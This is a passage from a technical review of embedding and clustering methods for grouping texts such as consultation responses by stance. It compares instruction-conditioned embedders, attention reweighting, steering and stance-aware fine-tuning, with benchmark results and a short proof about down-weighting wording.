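1. Draw a random sample of 3,000 texts and have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarise each one in at most ten words with the question in mind.
2. Embed the summaries with a generic model and divide them into 50 clusters with k-means.
3. Have the language model name each cluster, using texts from inside and outside it as examples.
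4. Have the language model assign each of the 3,000 original texts to one of the named categories.
5. Train a linear map on the generic embeddings of those texts and apply it to the whole collection.

The training loss has two parts. For two texts whose transformed vectors are a distance D apart, the first part adds D² if they have the same label and max(0, m − D)² if they do not. This pulls texts with the same label together and pushes the others apart until D reaches m. The second part penalises the map if another linear map can't recover the original vector from the transformed one, which preserves some of the general meaning.

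A linear map can raise s relative to v by stretching one direction in the space and shrinking another. But if two texts have the same generic vector, their transformed vectors will also be the same. The method therefore relies on the same premise as a plain instruction, that the generic embedding already contains the writer's position. It also applies one map to the entire collection, so it would work best if supporters differed from opponents in roughly the same direction whatever arguments they used.

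Feng and colleagues tested three generic models on nine datasets covering topic, country, language, emotion, intent, toxicity and similar labels, but not stance. The best transformed version averaged 66.0, compared with 45.6 for the same model without the transformation and 55.3 for the larger InBedder. These averages combine V-measures, correlations and accuracies, so they are only a rough guide. On the emotion and intent triplets, the score rose from 35 to 96.

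Leaving out the language model's summaries reduced the result from 52 to 16 on a hate-speech dataset that the researchers scored by both hatefulness and language. The researchers found that the generic embeddings did not separate hateful from non-hateful texts, so the clustering lost the non-hateful category. A linear map of the same kind of embeddings did much better with labels based on the summaries. This suggests that the distinction was present in the vectors but had little influence on the clustering, as with the country in the news articles.

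After about ten minutes of embedding, GSTransform took 77 seconds to process each question about the 127,600 articles. Three questions cost an estimated $0.96, including the language model's fees, compared with $13.51 for the larger InBedder. Small collections benefit less. For 10,000 articles, GSTransform took 68 seconds per question, while the smaller InBedder took 60.

Sampling is a bigger concern for a consultation. If 1% of respondents hold a position, the sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them, which may be too few to form their own category. The researchers acknowledge that random sampling can be sensitive to imbalanced data.

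### Borrowing a language model's attention

Luo and Chatziafratis propose Attention Relay, a method that needs no training or labels. They started from the gap on the emotion and intent test between Qwen3-Embedding and embedders trained without instructions. They wanted to close it by combining a generic embedder, which can represent the words of a text, with a language model that can identify which of those words matter for the question.

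The language model gets the text, then the question, then a request to answer in one word. At the point where the answer would begin, the model divides its attention among the tokens of the text, and the researchers record each token's share from one layer. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so the method matches them up by their characters. For an embedder that normally averages its token states, the new embedding is

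E(x, q) = Σ_i w_i u_i

where u_i is the embedder's own state for token i and w_i is the language model's share of attention for that token, with the shares adding up to 1. If a message has ten tokens, each normally has a weight of 0.1. If the language model puts half its attention on "confusing" when the question is about feelings, the weight of that word rises to 0.5. Some embedders take the final state of a single token instead of an average, and for these the method reweights the attention inside the model in the same way.

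Luo and Chatziafratis tried six language models and ten embedders. With weights from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the five embedders in their main comparison followed the question in 63 to 79% of the triplets, up from 50% but well short of the 95% for Qwen3-Embedding with an instruction. On the sentence pairs with their own questions, however, the relayed embeddings had correlations of 0.07 to 0.20 with the correct labels, while Qwen3-Embedding's was slightly below zero. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the words of a text, at most about a third of the gain remained, so most of the improvement comes from emphasising the right words.

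The method is also fast. Computing the weights took 4.6 milliseconds per news article on an H100, a newer graphics processor than the A100. The relay added at most 0.3 milliseconds to the embedder's own time. For 50,000 texts of that length, the whole process would take less than ten minutes per question.

Its main weakness is that it can emphasise only what the embedder already represents. For four of the five embedders, the gain in grouping articles by country was two to six times larger when the articles named the country or its people than when they only implied it. The researchers also say that the relay can't supply knowledge that only the language model has. Nor can it convey anything about the question except which words matter, so it can't convey how two entities relate. The researchers didn't test stance (their other tasks involved types of relation, entity and event), but both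 limits are serious for it. In the two sentences about Clinton and Trump with the names swapped, emphasising "presidential" and "manipulative" would help only if the embedder's states for those words already recorded which candidate each one described.

### Subtracting the general meaning

Another training-free approach takes the embedding from the language model itself. PonTE, an earlier method, asks the model to express a text "in one word in terms of" some condition, such as the emotion, and uses the model's state at the end of the prompt as the embedding. Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Focusing Condition* that such vectors still contain a lot of general meaning. On a dataset of tweets, the emotion vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with vectors made without any condition.

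Their method, self-contrastive steering, tries to remove the general part while the model is running. It processes the prompt normally up to a chosen layer, where it computes the attention output of the last token twice. The first result, v, uses the full prompt. For the second, v₀, the method hides the condition and renumbers the remaining tokens so that there is no gap. It then replaces v with

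v′ = α(v − v₀)

where α is a scaling factor, and lets the model finish as usual. If v is the sum of a general part g(x) and a part c(x, q) that depends on the condition, and v₀ is just g(x), the subtraction leaves α · c(x, q). Since each text has its own v₀, this is more than a common shift. One possible drawback for stance is that g(x) may contain some of the writer's position, and the subtraction would remove that too.

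The improvements are consistent but mostly small, and stance was not one of the tasks. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average over seven datasets rose from 42.3 to 45.6. The V-measure rose from 39.9 to 45.5 for grouping tweets by emotion, from 34.8 to 37.0 for grouping Amazon reviews by star rating, and from 32.5 to 34.2 for grouping them by product category. Results for star ratings also improved by 2.8 points in German and 2.6 in Spanish. Accuracy on toxicity went from 57.7% to 58.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

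Processing each text took 70 to 80 milliseconds on an older V100 processor, or about an hour for 50,000 texts, and the extra attention step accounted for almost none of that time. But the method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models. Cheng and colleagues also chose the layer and scaling factor separately for each dataset, from up to 57 combinations. An analyst without labelled responses couldn't repeat that search, although the researchers found that layers 5 and 6 generally worked on the three datasets they examined. The wording of the condition still mattered after steering, and changing it from "the star" to "the star rating" raised the score for grouping reviews from 32.4 to 37.0.

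### One collection, two correct groupings

Most of these studies report how well a method brings out the requested aspect. Pang-Naylor, Manivasagan and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Clustering with LLM-driven Embeddings*, also looked at what happens to an aspect that wasn't requested. They used 1,000 customer support messages, 414 programming questions from Stack Overflow and 10,318 Reddit posts, each with two independent sets of labels, neither of them for stance. One set described the subject matter (the topic of the inquiry, the programming language or the subreddit), and the other described the writer's tone or purpose.

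Without an instruction, NV-Embed, an embedding model trained to take instructions, grouped the texts by subject matter and almost completely missed the other aspect. The researchers compared two ways to capture it. One put an instruction before the text, as the instruction-conditioned models described earlier do. The other had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each text before embedding, either keeping only what was relevant to the requested aspect or removing what related to the subject matter. The table gives the V-measure for the aspect that the generic clusters missed, converted to a 100-point scale.

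| Method | Sentiment (customer support) | Purpose of the question (Stack Overflow) | Type of comment (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction | 73 | 4 | 22 |
| Instruction that lists the categories | 95 | 4 | 20 |
| Rewriting to keep the requested aspect | 98 | 2 | 13 |
| Rewriting to remove the subject matter | 70 | 29 | 12 |
| Language model assigns the categories directly | 92 | 46 | 22 |

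The customer support result probably best shows that a short instruction can completely change a grouping. The match with sentiment rose from zero to 73, while the match with topic fell from 81 to 4. It was also an easy case, since the messages were either positive or rude, and words such as "bloody" and "damn" identify the rude ones.

On Stack Overflow, the instruction had almost no effect. Pang-Naylor and colleagues suggest that this is because programming vocabulary fills the posts and their purpose is harder to detect. Only rewriting the posts to remove the subject matter made much difference, and it still did much worse than having the language model assign the categories. Consultation responses may have the same problem, since they can use many words about the policy and leave the reader to infer the position.

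Rewriting can work with models that don't take instructions. With SBERT, an older generic model, adding an instruction left the sentiment score at 0, but keeping only the relevant text raised it to 58. On the other two datasets the benefit was small or absent. Rewriting also requires a language model call for every text, and altering what citizens wrote raises other problems.

### How close these tasks are to stance

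The product category and news topic tasks are the least informative for this purpose because a model can do well on them just by grouping texts by topic, as it can on the leaderboard's clustering tasks.

Emotion is more relevant, because two messages about the same thing can differ in emotion. The triplets show that a question can override similarity of subject matter, which any method for grouping by stance has to do. But emotion, unlike stance, doesn't depend on a target. An angry response might support a ban or oppose it, and tone revealed little about stance in the tweets on abortion. GPT-4 also wrote the test messages to express just two emotions, which are probably easier to tell apart than the positions in real responses.

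The target of a star rating is always the product under review, so the model never has to work out whether praise for one thing implies opposition to another, as it does with the tweet about Jeb Bush. Grouping reviews by rating therefore looks like an easier version of the problem, and the score of 37 on it is not very encouraging.

Feng and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions, which may be the closest match in form to "Does the writer support the ban?" Their question about Amazon reviews was whether a sentence was counterfactual, meaning it described something that hadn't happened. The larger InBedder had a V-measure of 1.4, so its two clusters were almost unrelated to the correct answer, while GSTransform reached about 34. When the question was whether a comment was toxic, InBedder chose the right match 55% of the time and GSTransform at most 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

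These results show that good performance on open questions about topic or emotion need not carry over to a yes-or-no question. One possible cause is that InBedder's training removed stopwords. Standard stopword lists often include "no" and "not", and if InBedder's did, training would have deleted the words that distinguish many negative answers from positive ones. The results don't show that InBedder would fail on stance, which may be easier to recognise than a counterfactual.

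## Do current models follow a stance instruction?

Emotions, star ratings and counterfactuals are only stand-ins for stance. Three 2026 studies gave embedding models instructions about stance itself. In two of them, such an instruction brought little or no improvement in models without extra training. The third used one in a classifier that was right 87 to 90% of the time, but the classifier also relied on hundreds of labelled examples per topic.

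### A benchmark made from people's votes

Blair and colleagues built their benchmark from 11 datasets in which people wrote their own opinions and judged other statements. Five are Polis conversations on subjects such as Brexit and a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. Three come from Remesh and concern campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble. The remaining three are surveys, two on abortion and one on personalised chatbots, in which participants rated statements written by a language model. Altogether, 1,462 participants judged 3,958 statements.

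Each test item combines a participant's own text with two statements, one of which the participant rated higher than the other. A model succeeds if it places the text closer to the higher-rated statement, so guessing scores 50%. These triplets are "natural" because nobody has altered their wording to make them difficult.

The overall score is the average of separate scores for the 11 datasets. This prevents one Polis conversation in Bowling Green, which supplies 93% of the 1.46 million triplets, from dominating the overall score. But it also gives very small datasets a lot of weight. Four of the Polis conversations have a combined total of only 19 participants in the test data, but make up four elevenths of the average.

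The table shows the scores of some of the models without any further training, in per cent.

| Model | What the model received besides the text | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | Nothing | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Nothing | 62.9 | Not reported |
| e5-large-v2 | The label "query" or "passage" | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | A standard search prompt on the participant's text | 59.2 | 6.3 |
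| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Nothing | 57.8 | 8.2 |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | A stance prompt on the participant's text | 53.8 | Not reported |
| Stella-en-1.5B | A stance prompt on the participant's text | 52.7 | Not reported |

On natural triplets, the best untuned model is only 15 points better than guessing. No embedding could reach 100%, partly because short comments often contain too little information to tell what their writers would endorse. GPT-4o sorted 913 errors made by the researchers' fine-tuned model and attributed about a fifth of them to this lack of information.

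In the 875 hard triplets, shared vocabulary no longer helps a model match opinions by stance. GPT-4o wrote both the agreeing and the reversed version of each participant's text. BGE-large rated the reversed version as more similar to the original in about 94% of cases, so it chose the agreeing version only about 6% of the time. A model that ignored both stance and wording would score around 50%, so this result shows that wording consistently overrides stance. Sentence-T5-XL scores near 50%, which suggests that the effects of stance and wording roughly cancel out.

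These triplets are a stress test and don't predict how many answers a model would misplace in a real consultation, where few people write near-copies of their opponents' answers. The labels come from the instructions given to GPT-4o, so some may be wrong because the rewrite didn't cleanly keep or reverse the opinion.

Blair and colleagues also checked how well an untuned model groups people. They averaged the sentence-T5-XL embeddings of each Remesh participant's comments and clustered the participants with k-means, using 3 to 10 clusters. On average, participants approved of comments from their own cluster 5.6 percentage points more often than comments from other clusters. With randomly shuffled clusters, the difference never exceeded half a point. The grouping was clearest for campus protests, at 6 to 10 points, and weakest for the right to assemble, where people approved of most comments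 anyway. The groups a generic embedding produces are therefore related to agreement, but too weakly for an analyst to treat them as camps.

### A prompt that asks for the same stance

Two of the 25 models in the full comparison take free-form instructions. Alibaba's GTE-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct was trained on a wide range of instructions, while Stella-en-1.5B was trained mainly with two fixed prompts. The researchers instructed both models to retrieve other statements that "share the same stance and underlying values" as the participant's text.

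GTE-Qwen2 averaged 53.8% with both the stance prompt and its standard prompt for web search. Stella scored 52.7% with the stance prompt, 52.8% with its standard prompt for finding similar sentences and 49.4% with its standard search prompt. The choice of prompt therefore affected Stella's score somewhat, but mentioning stance did not improve on a plain request for similarity. GTE-Qwen2 is the fairer test because its training included many kinds of instruction.

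The model could have got different triplets right with each prompt, so equal averages don't prove that the stance prompt did nothing. But if the prompt had made stance much more prominent, the average should have risen. The two prompted models also had the lowest scores of all 25 models. On one of the abortion surveys, Stella scored 43.5%, worse than guessing, while sentence-T5-XL scored 81.1% without a prompt. These scores don't show that the instruction caused the gap, because the models differ in many other ways and the paper doesn't report how the two prompted models score without a prompt.

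The prompt was also weaker than one an analyst would write. It referred to "a contested social or political issue" without specifying which one, and it applied only to the participant's text.

A one-sided prompt has less to work with. Let q be the vector for the participant's text, and p and n the vectors for the preferred and less preferred statements, all of length 1. The model ranks the statements correctly if

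q · (p − n) > 0

The instruction can change q but not p − n. If it adds the same vector d to every participant's text, q · (p − n) changes by d · (p − n) for every participant who compares those two statements. This pushes supporters and opponents towards the same statement, so any gain for one group is likely to be a loss for the other. A common shift is harmless in clustering with a two-sided instruction.

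Even a useful one-sided instruction has to do more. In the simple model with stance on one axis and wording on the other, put the anchor at (s, v), the agreeing text at (s, −v) and the reversed text at (−s, v). If the instruction moves only the anchor, to (s′, v′), the ranking is correct when

s′/v′ > v/s

With the values estimated earlier from the triplet about religion and politics, the anchor's ratio of stance to wording would have to rise by 38%. If the instruction changed all three texts in the same way, a rise of 18% would be enough. A model could therefore fail this test and still group texts by stance when every text has the instruction.

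Blair and colleagues report hard-triplet scores for four encoders without a stance prompt, but they leave out the most informative result, the hard-triplet scores for GTE-Qwen2 and Stella with one. On natural triplets, a prompt that shifted attention from vocabulary to stance could gain some correct answers but lose others that came from shared vocabulary. On hard triplets, shared vocabulary favors the wrong answer, so a prompt that worked would have clearly improved the scores.

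### Finding arguments for and against a claim

A different kind of test names the question and uses a much larger model. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave models a short instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", followed by a claim. The models had to find suitable arguments in a collection that covers many claims. The evaluation used five wordings of the instruction for support and five for attack.

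An argument can be wrong for a query because it is about a different claim, or because it is about the right claim but takes the wrong side. The second kind is a hard negative. The researchers define the stance error as the share of hard negatives among the R arguments closest to the query, where R is the number of correct arguments for that query in the collection.

The table gives results, in per cent, for untuned models on a set of 71 claims. The last two columns split the stance error by what the instruction asked for.

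| Model | Correct | Stance error | Wrong claim | Stance error, support requested | Stance error, attack requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7 | 39.7 | 0.7 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 53.1 | 45.9 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 50.7 |
| BGE-Large | 41.9 | 38.1 | 19.9 | 42.0 | 34.2 |

A model that always found the right claim but ignored the instruction would have a stance error of about 50%, since the set has 295 supporting and 303 attacking arguments. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is about 10 points better than this baseline, so the instruction has a small effect. INSTRUCTOR-XL is only about 4 points better. BGE-Large makes the fewest stance errors only because a fifth of its results concern the wrong claim. Of its results on the right claim, 48% take the wrong side. BGE-Large is also a weak test of whether models follow instructions, since BGE models normally use one standard search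 prompt.

INSTRUCTOR-XL returned slightly more supporting than attacking arguments even when instructed to return attacks. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also made more errors on attacks than on support, possibly because supporting arguments tend to repeat the claim's terms and so are already more similar to it.

The stance error was lower on the main evaluation set of 750 claims, at 33.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 41.1% for INSTRUCTOR-XL, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models followed the instruction better. Some of these claims have arguments on only one side, so a model can't make a stance error on them, and the 50% baseline doesn't apply.

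There is reason to expect better results in clustering. To retrieve arguments against a claim, the embedding model has to place the query near texts that contradict the claim. In the simple model, this means moving a claim at s on the stance axis to somewhere near −s. In clustering, each response only has to stay on its own side and move closer to others on that side, so no reversal is needed.

The test also suits some models better than others. INSTRUCTOR may have done poorly partly because the instructions differed in form from those in its training and were applied only to the query. That doesn't explain the errors of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which takes query-only instructions by default.

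### What happens when the stance word is removed

Sparacino and colleagues also tried to measure how much attention the models pay to the instruction. They deleted one word at a time from the query and recorded how the similarity changed. For a query Q, an argument D and a word w, the change is

Δ_w = cos(Q without w, D) − cos(Q, D)

They then added up the absolute values of these changes and calculated what share came from words in the claim. On the training arguments, 75% of the total for Qwen3-Embedding-8B came from the claim and 25% from the instruction.

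The researchers take the instruction's low share as a sign that the model concentrates on the topic, but the share also depends on length. Most of the instructions have three or four words. If every word matters equally, a three-word instruction paired with a nine-word claim will account for 25% of the total. A low share is therefore weak evidence on its own.

A second measure, directional impact, is more useful because it keeps the signs. It averages Δ_w over the words in the instruction that express a stance, such as "rejecting". Suppose the instruction asks for statements rejecting rent control, and the argument is in favour of it. If the similarity is 0.70 without "rejecting" and 0.60 with it, the word has lowered the similarity of an unwanted argument, and the directional impact is 0.10. For a hard negative, the directional impact should be positive if the model follows the instruction.

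The average shift for Qwen3-Embedding-8B was 0.036 on the training arguments and 0.024 on arguments about claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for fact-checking. The researchers describe these shifts as near zero. They are in the right direction, though, and cosine gaps between competing texts can also be small. In the triplet about religion and politics, a gap of 0.05 was enough to put the wrong statement first, though with a different model.

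The stance word changes the ranking only if it also affects supporting and attacking arguments differently. If deleting "rejecting" raises the similarity of both kinds by 0.036, the order stays the same. Sparacino and colleagues add that deleting a word can make the query ungrammatical, which may itself change the similarity. The stance error is the better guide, and it is consistent with the small positive impact in showing that the instruction helps a little.

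### Reading the query and the argument together

An embedding model processes the query and each argument separately and can compare them only through their vectors. The researchers therefore tried a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each candidate and scores the pair. In principle, this lets the word "rejecting" interact directly with the words of the argument.

Reordering the results of the untuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B with Qwen3-Reranker-8B barely changed the overall stance error, which fell from 39.7% to 38.5%. The error fell from 36.3% to 30.5% when the instruction was to find supporting arguments, but rose from 43.0% to 46.5% when it was to find attacks. The reranker mostly strengthened the existing bias toward supporting arguments.

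This makes it less likely that the main problem is compressing a text into a single vector, because a reranker doesn't do that. A more plausible cause is that both models' training rewarded relevance to the topic and seldom penalised an argument for taking the wrong side. But one reranker from the same family as the embedding model isn't enough to establish the cause. The result also doesn't apply to a general language model that an analyst asks to judge each response, because such a model is trained very differently.

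### High accuracy with labelled examples

One result seems to contradict all this. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models shift people's opinions by editing social media posts. To measure such shifts, they placed thousands of posts on a scale from "against" to "in favour", which they built from instruction-conditioned embeddings.

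They used five large models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter version of KaLM. The prompt was close to what an analyst would write: "Classify the stance of the following text as either supporting or opposing", followed by the topic. The researchers then averaged the embeddings of all the texts that people had labelled as in favour, and did the same for those labelled as against. A new text with embedding t gets the score

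1 / (1 + e^(−(cos(t, m₊) − cos(t, m₋))/τ))

where m₊ and m₋ are the two averages and τ controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. A score above 0.5 means that the text is closer to the supporting average. The final score is a weighted average over the five models.

The combined classifier correctly classified 90.1% of single-sentence arguments on eight topics, including nuclear energy and the death penalty, and 86.6% of tweets from the SemEval-2016 collection that Mohammad and colleagues labelled. Accuracy by topic ranged from 82% for feminism to 93% for cloning. Each of the five models did nearly as well alone, scoring 87 to 90% on the sentences and 84 to 86% on the tweets.

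These figures are probably a little too high, because the averages include the texts being classified. A check on abortion, the only topic in both collections, avoids this overlap. With averages from the sentences, the classifier was right about 84.4% of the tweets, compared with 87.6% when the averages came from the tweets themselves. With averages from the tweets, it was right about 83.2% of the sentences, compared with 83.8% when the averages came from the sentences themselves. So most of the accuracy doesn't come from the overlap, and at least on abortion, it carries over from web sentences to tweets.

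The labels could account for much of this success. When the two averages have the same length, the difference between the cosine scores is proportional to

t · (m₊ − m₋)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels anything that supporters and opponents have in common. For the four earlier texts at (s, v), (s, −v), (−s, v) and (−s, −v), the supporting average is (s, 0) and the opposing average is (−s, 0). The classifier therefore uses only the stance axis and gets all four texts right, however small s is. With s = 1 and v = 2, k-means would instead group them by how people write.

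An accuracy of 90% therefore shows that the embeddings contain information about stance and a few hundred labelled texts are enough to find it. It doesn't show that texts with the same stance are close together, which clustering without labels requires. The same gap appeared with the countries in the news articles.

It is also unclear how much the prompt helped. Tsirtsis and colleagues say they added it to separate the two classes more clearly, but they don't report results without it. Generic embeddings might do almost as well with the same labelled averages. The method also has only two reference points, so it has no category for neutral answers, which someone analysing a consultation would often need to identify.

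Their main experiment gives another reason to doubt that the classifier separates stance from wording. The researchers asked language models to improve posts without changing their meaning, then scored the results. After one of Google's Gemma 3 models edited posts against feminism, the classifier placed 61% of them in favour. Almost no posts moved from in favour to against. The researchers attribute this to bias in the language model, and found that telling a model to adopt a particular ideology moved the scores in the expected direction. But editing also changes a post's style, and their check on changes of format covered only abortion. Some of the apparent changes in stance could be classifier errors, because the classifier may associate polished prose with one side.

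### Why an instruction may have so little effect

Myntti and colleagues suspect that training has the same gap as the benchmarks they criticise. A model trained to match questions with answers is shown several wrong answers for each question, but seldom a paraphrase of the question. It can therefore do well by staying close to the question, regardless of the instruction.

Their measurements fit this account. They calculated displacement, which is how far a query moves when the instruction is added:

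displacement = 1 − cos(query alone, query with instruction)

On the science questions, the benchmark effectively favoured instructions that left the query's embedding nearly unchanged. For seven of the eight models, the prompts that moved the query least tended to score highest. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the rank correlation between the distance moved and the score was −0.85, and most of the relevant prompts made the query slightly less similar to the correct answer. If following the instruction were the key to finding answers, the better prompts should have moved the query towards its answer.

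With its best prompt, Octen-Embedding-8B ranked the correct answer first for 14.9% of the questions. Adding paraphrases to the pool reduced this to 0.5%. The other seven models also lost more than half of their correct answers.

Some models did better on translation, where they had to find the translation of an English sentence while ignoring an English paraphrase. With their best prompts and languages, multilingual-e5-large-instruct still put the translation first in 95.4% of cases and Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1-0.6b in 95.6%, both down from about 99%. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B fell from 97.7% to 50%. Weak instruction-following is therefore avoidable in embedding models. The researchers suggest that training on a mixture of tasks may have given the models more varied wrong answers for translation.

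To test the explanation directly, they trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B further on questions and answers. Each question came with eight wrong texts, and in half of the examples one of these was a paraphrase of the question. The same paraphrase counted as correct when the instruction asked for similar sentences, so the model had to use the instruction to choose the right text. With paraphrases in the pool, the share of questions for which it ranked the right passage first rose from 1.4% to 47%. Without them, the share fell slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%. A separate model trained on translation improved from 10% to 57%.

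In a control run, the researchers repeated the training on the same data without the paraphrases as wrong answers, and the model did not get better at rejecting them. The improvement must therefore come from including those wrong answers and not just from more training on the task.

The equivalent for stance would be an opposing opinion in nearly the same words, used as a wrong answer when the instruction asks for texts with the same position. If models rarely see such examples, the high stance error of Qwen3-Embedding-8B is unsurprising. But applying Myntti and colleagues' explanation to stance is an inference, and they call the explanation itself a hypothesis. They trained only one base model and studied question answering and translation, not clustering.

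The simplest version of the explanation does not easily account for INSTRUCTOR-XL, which was wrong about stance nearly half the time even though INSTRUCTOR's training included similar texts with different labels as negatives. The unfamiliar form of the prompt could be responsible, or the model may have learned to separate texts by the labels in its training, such as sentiment, without learning how an argument relates to a claim.

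### What the tests leave open for clustering

One could still argue that an instruction is enough, because none of these studies used it properly. The analyst of a consultation would put the same instruction on every response and name the question in it. Blair and colleagues prompted two small models, put the instruction on only one side of each comparison and did not name the issue in it. Sparacino and colleagues used a larger model and a specific claim, but they also put the instruction on only one side. Scores can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording, so a single stance prompt may not show what a model can do.

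This objection has some support. In the customer messages described earlier, a two-sided instruction switched the clusters almost completely from topic to sentiment. The embeddings also contain more information about agreement than their distances reflect, since a projection learned from votes raised the accuracy of sentence-T5-XL on the natural triplets to 77.6%. But a two-sided instruction hardly changed the clusters of the programming questions, and the argument that stance would behave like sentiment is still an analogy.

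None of the four papers reports a test that clusters opinions by stance using a large model and a two-sided, question-specific instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues came closest. They used large models, named the topic and gave every text the same prompt, but they classified the texts using labels instead of clustering them. Blair and colleagues clustered participants, but with a generic model and no prompt.

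Such a test would need little new material. A researcher could embed the labelled tweets and sentences with the same five models, then divide each topic into two clusters with k-means, using the labels only to score the result. The test would need at least three versions of the embeddings: one with no prompt, one with a prompt that names the topic but asks for something other than stance, and one with a prompt that asks for the stance. Naming the topic could by itself improve on the version with no prompt, so the stance prompt would have to outperform both of the others to provide evidence that the request for stance had worked.

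The collection would also need opposing opinions expressed in similar words. Otherwise a model could produce good clusters just because supporters and opponents of a policy use different vocabulary, as they often do in tweets. Running the same comparison on the 875 hard triplets, with the prompt on all three texts and the topic named, would show whether the instruction still works when opposing opinions are worded more alike than opinions that agree.

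## The case for training stance into the model

An alternative to rewording the instruction is to retrain the model. People who agree often use the same words, so a model can often do well on ordinary training data by matching vocabulary. On this view, a model learns stance only from examples where relying on the wording gives the wrong answer.

### Learning from online debates

*I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024), an early attempt, used arguments about controversial claims from Kialo, a debate site where users attach supporting and opposing arguments to a claim. The collection has 5,631 discussions and about 430,000 arguments. In each training triplet, the anchor is a claim, the positive is an argument for it and the negative is an argument against it. The researchers kept a tenth of the discussions for testing, so the test topics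 were new to the model.

One of the losses they tried is the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

Here D is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin the researchers choose. If the supporting argument is 0.3 from the claim, the opposing argument is 0.6 from it and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.2. The loss reaches zero once the opposing argument is at least 0.5 further from the claim than the supporting one. Moderate margins worked best. A large margin separates the two sides more strongly but may hide finer differences of opinion.

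Part of the motive was to save time. A classifier that compares stances by reading two texts together must run once for every pair. The researchers estimate that this would take about four and a half hours for 1,000 sentences, compared with about four and a half minutes using embeddings. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of embeddings, because an analyst with one question could have a model judge each response once instead of comparing pairs.

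Retraining can also damage a model's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Here, the model could learn to separate the two sides but no longer recognise which texts share a topic. Ghafouri and colleagues report that they limited the forgetting by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

They also removed training triplets in which any two texts had a low similarity according to the original model, because a reply such as "I disagree" expresses no stance without its context. This removes noise, but probably also supporting arguments that share few words with the claim, which are the examples that would best teach a model to recognize stance regardless of wording.

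The resulting model, StanceAware-SBERT, works on simple sentences. According to its Hugging Face page, *Stance-Aware Sentence Transformers for Opinion Mining*, the training lowered the cosine similarity between "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I hate pineapple on pizza" from 0.86 to 0.57, while the similarity between loving and liking it stayed at 0.97. The model may have trouble with subtle differences in stance and texts containing several arguments, according to the page.

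On the votes that Blair and colleagues collected from deliberation platforms and surveys, the improvement nearly disappears. StanceAware-SBERT ranked 58.5% of the natural triplets correctly, compared with 57.8% for all-mpnet-base-v2, the model it started from. Much of this weak result comes from the survey about personalised chatbots, where accuracy fell from 60.4% to 36.4%. Across the other ten datasets, average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 60.7%. Debate arguments may be poor preparation for a survey in which people rate proposals for how a chatbot should behave, but this is a guess.

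### Why the examples need to conflict

Blair and colleagues argue that a trainer has to set wording against stance deliberately. They suppose that the stance and values relevant to a topic lie along a small number of directions in the embedding space, which they call the preference subspace. Let a_S be the part of the anchor's vector inside that subspace and a_N the rest, and split the vectors of the preferred text p and the other text n in the same way. For vectors of length 1,

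cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_N · (p_N − n_N)

The two terms on the right, Δ_S and Δ_N, are the stance and nuisance margins from earlier. For a hard triplet in the simple model with stance on one axis and wording on the other, they are 2s² and −2v². The values for the triplet about religion and politics give 0.13 and −0.18, which add up to the observed −0.05.

If a scoring rule gives the nuisance margin a weight λ, the total is Δ_S + λΔ_N. Cosine similarity corresponds to λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores wording. In the example, the ranking is correct when λ is below 0.72.

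The hard-triplet condition describes training data in which wording is no help:

E[Δ_N | a_S, p_S, n_S] ≤ 0

with a strictly negative value for at least some of the triplets. In other words, among triplets with the same stance parts, the wording on average favours the wrong text or neither text. Theorem 1 concerns the expected loss

R(λ) = E[log(1 + e^−(Δ_S + λΔ_N))]

and states that, if the condition holds, R(λ) is lower than R(1) for every λ from 0 up to 1. Reducing the weight on wording therefore always improves on cosine similarity for such data.

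The proof has two main steps. For a single triplet, the total margin is a straight-line function of λ, and log(1 + e^−u) is a convex function of u, so the loss is convex in λ. An average of convex functions is also convex, which means that the slope of R never decreases as λ rises. The second step is to show that the slope is already positive at λ = 0, where it equals

R′(0) = E[−Δ_N / (1 + e^Δ_S)]

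The denominator is positive and depends only on the stance parts, so the average can be taken first over Δ_N with the stance parts fixed. Under the condition, that inner average is never positive and is sometimes negative, so R′(0) is positive. Because the slope starts positive and never decreases, the loss rises all the way from λ = 0 to λ = 1. For the triplet about religion and politics, the loss is 0.63 at λ = 0, 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and 0.72 at λ = 1.

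By the same formula, training on ordinary data can teach a model to rely on wording. If people who agree share vocabulary, Δ_N is positive on average and R′(0) is negative, so a model that ignored wording could lower its loss by starting to use it.

The theorem is a limited guide to real training because it compares scoring rules within a fixed space, whereas training changes the whole model, and because it assumes that stance and wording occupy perpendicular directions. It also implies that the loss keeps falling when λ drops slightly below zero, since the slope is still positive at λ = 0. A negative λ counts similar wording against a match, which would push apart two people who made the same point in the same words. For this reason, Blair and colleagues stop training before the model has fully fitted the hard triplets.

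### Writing opinions that disagree in similar words

Such examples are rare in natural data, so the researchers had language models write them:

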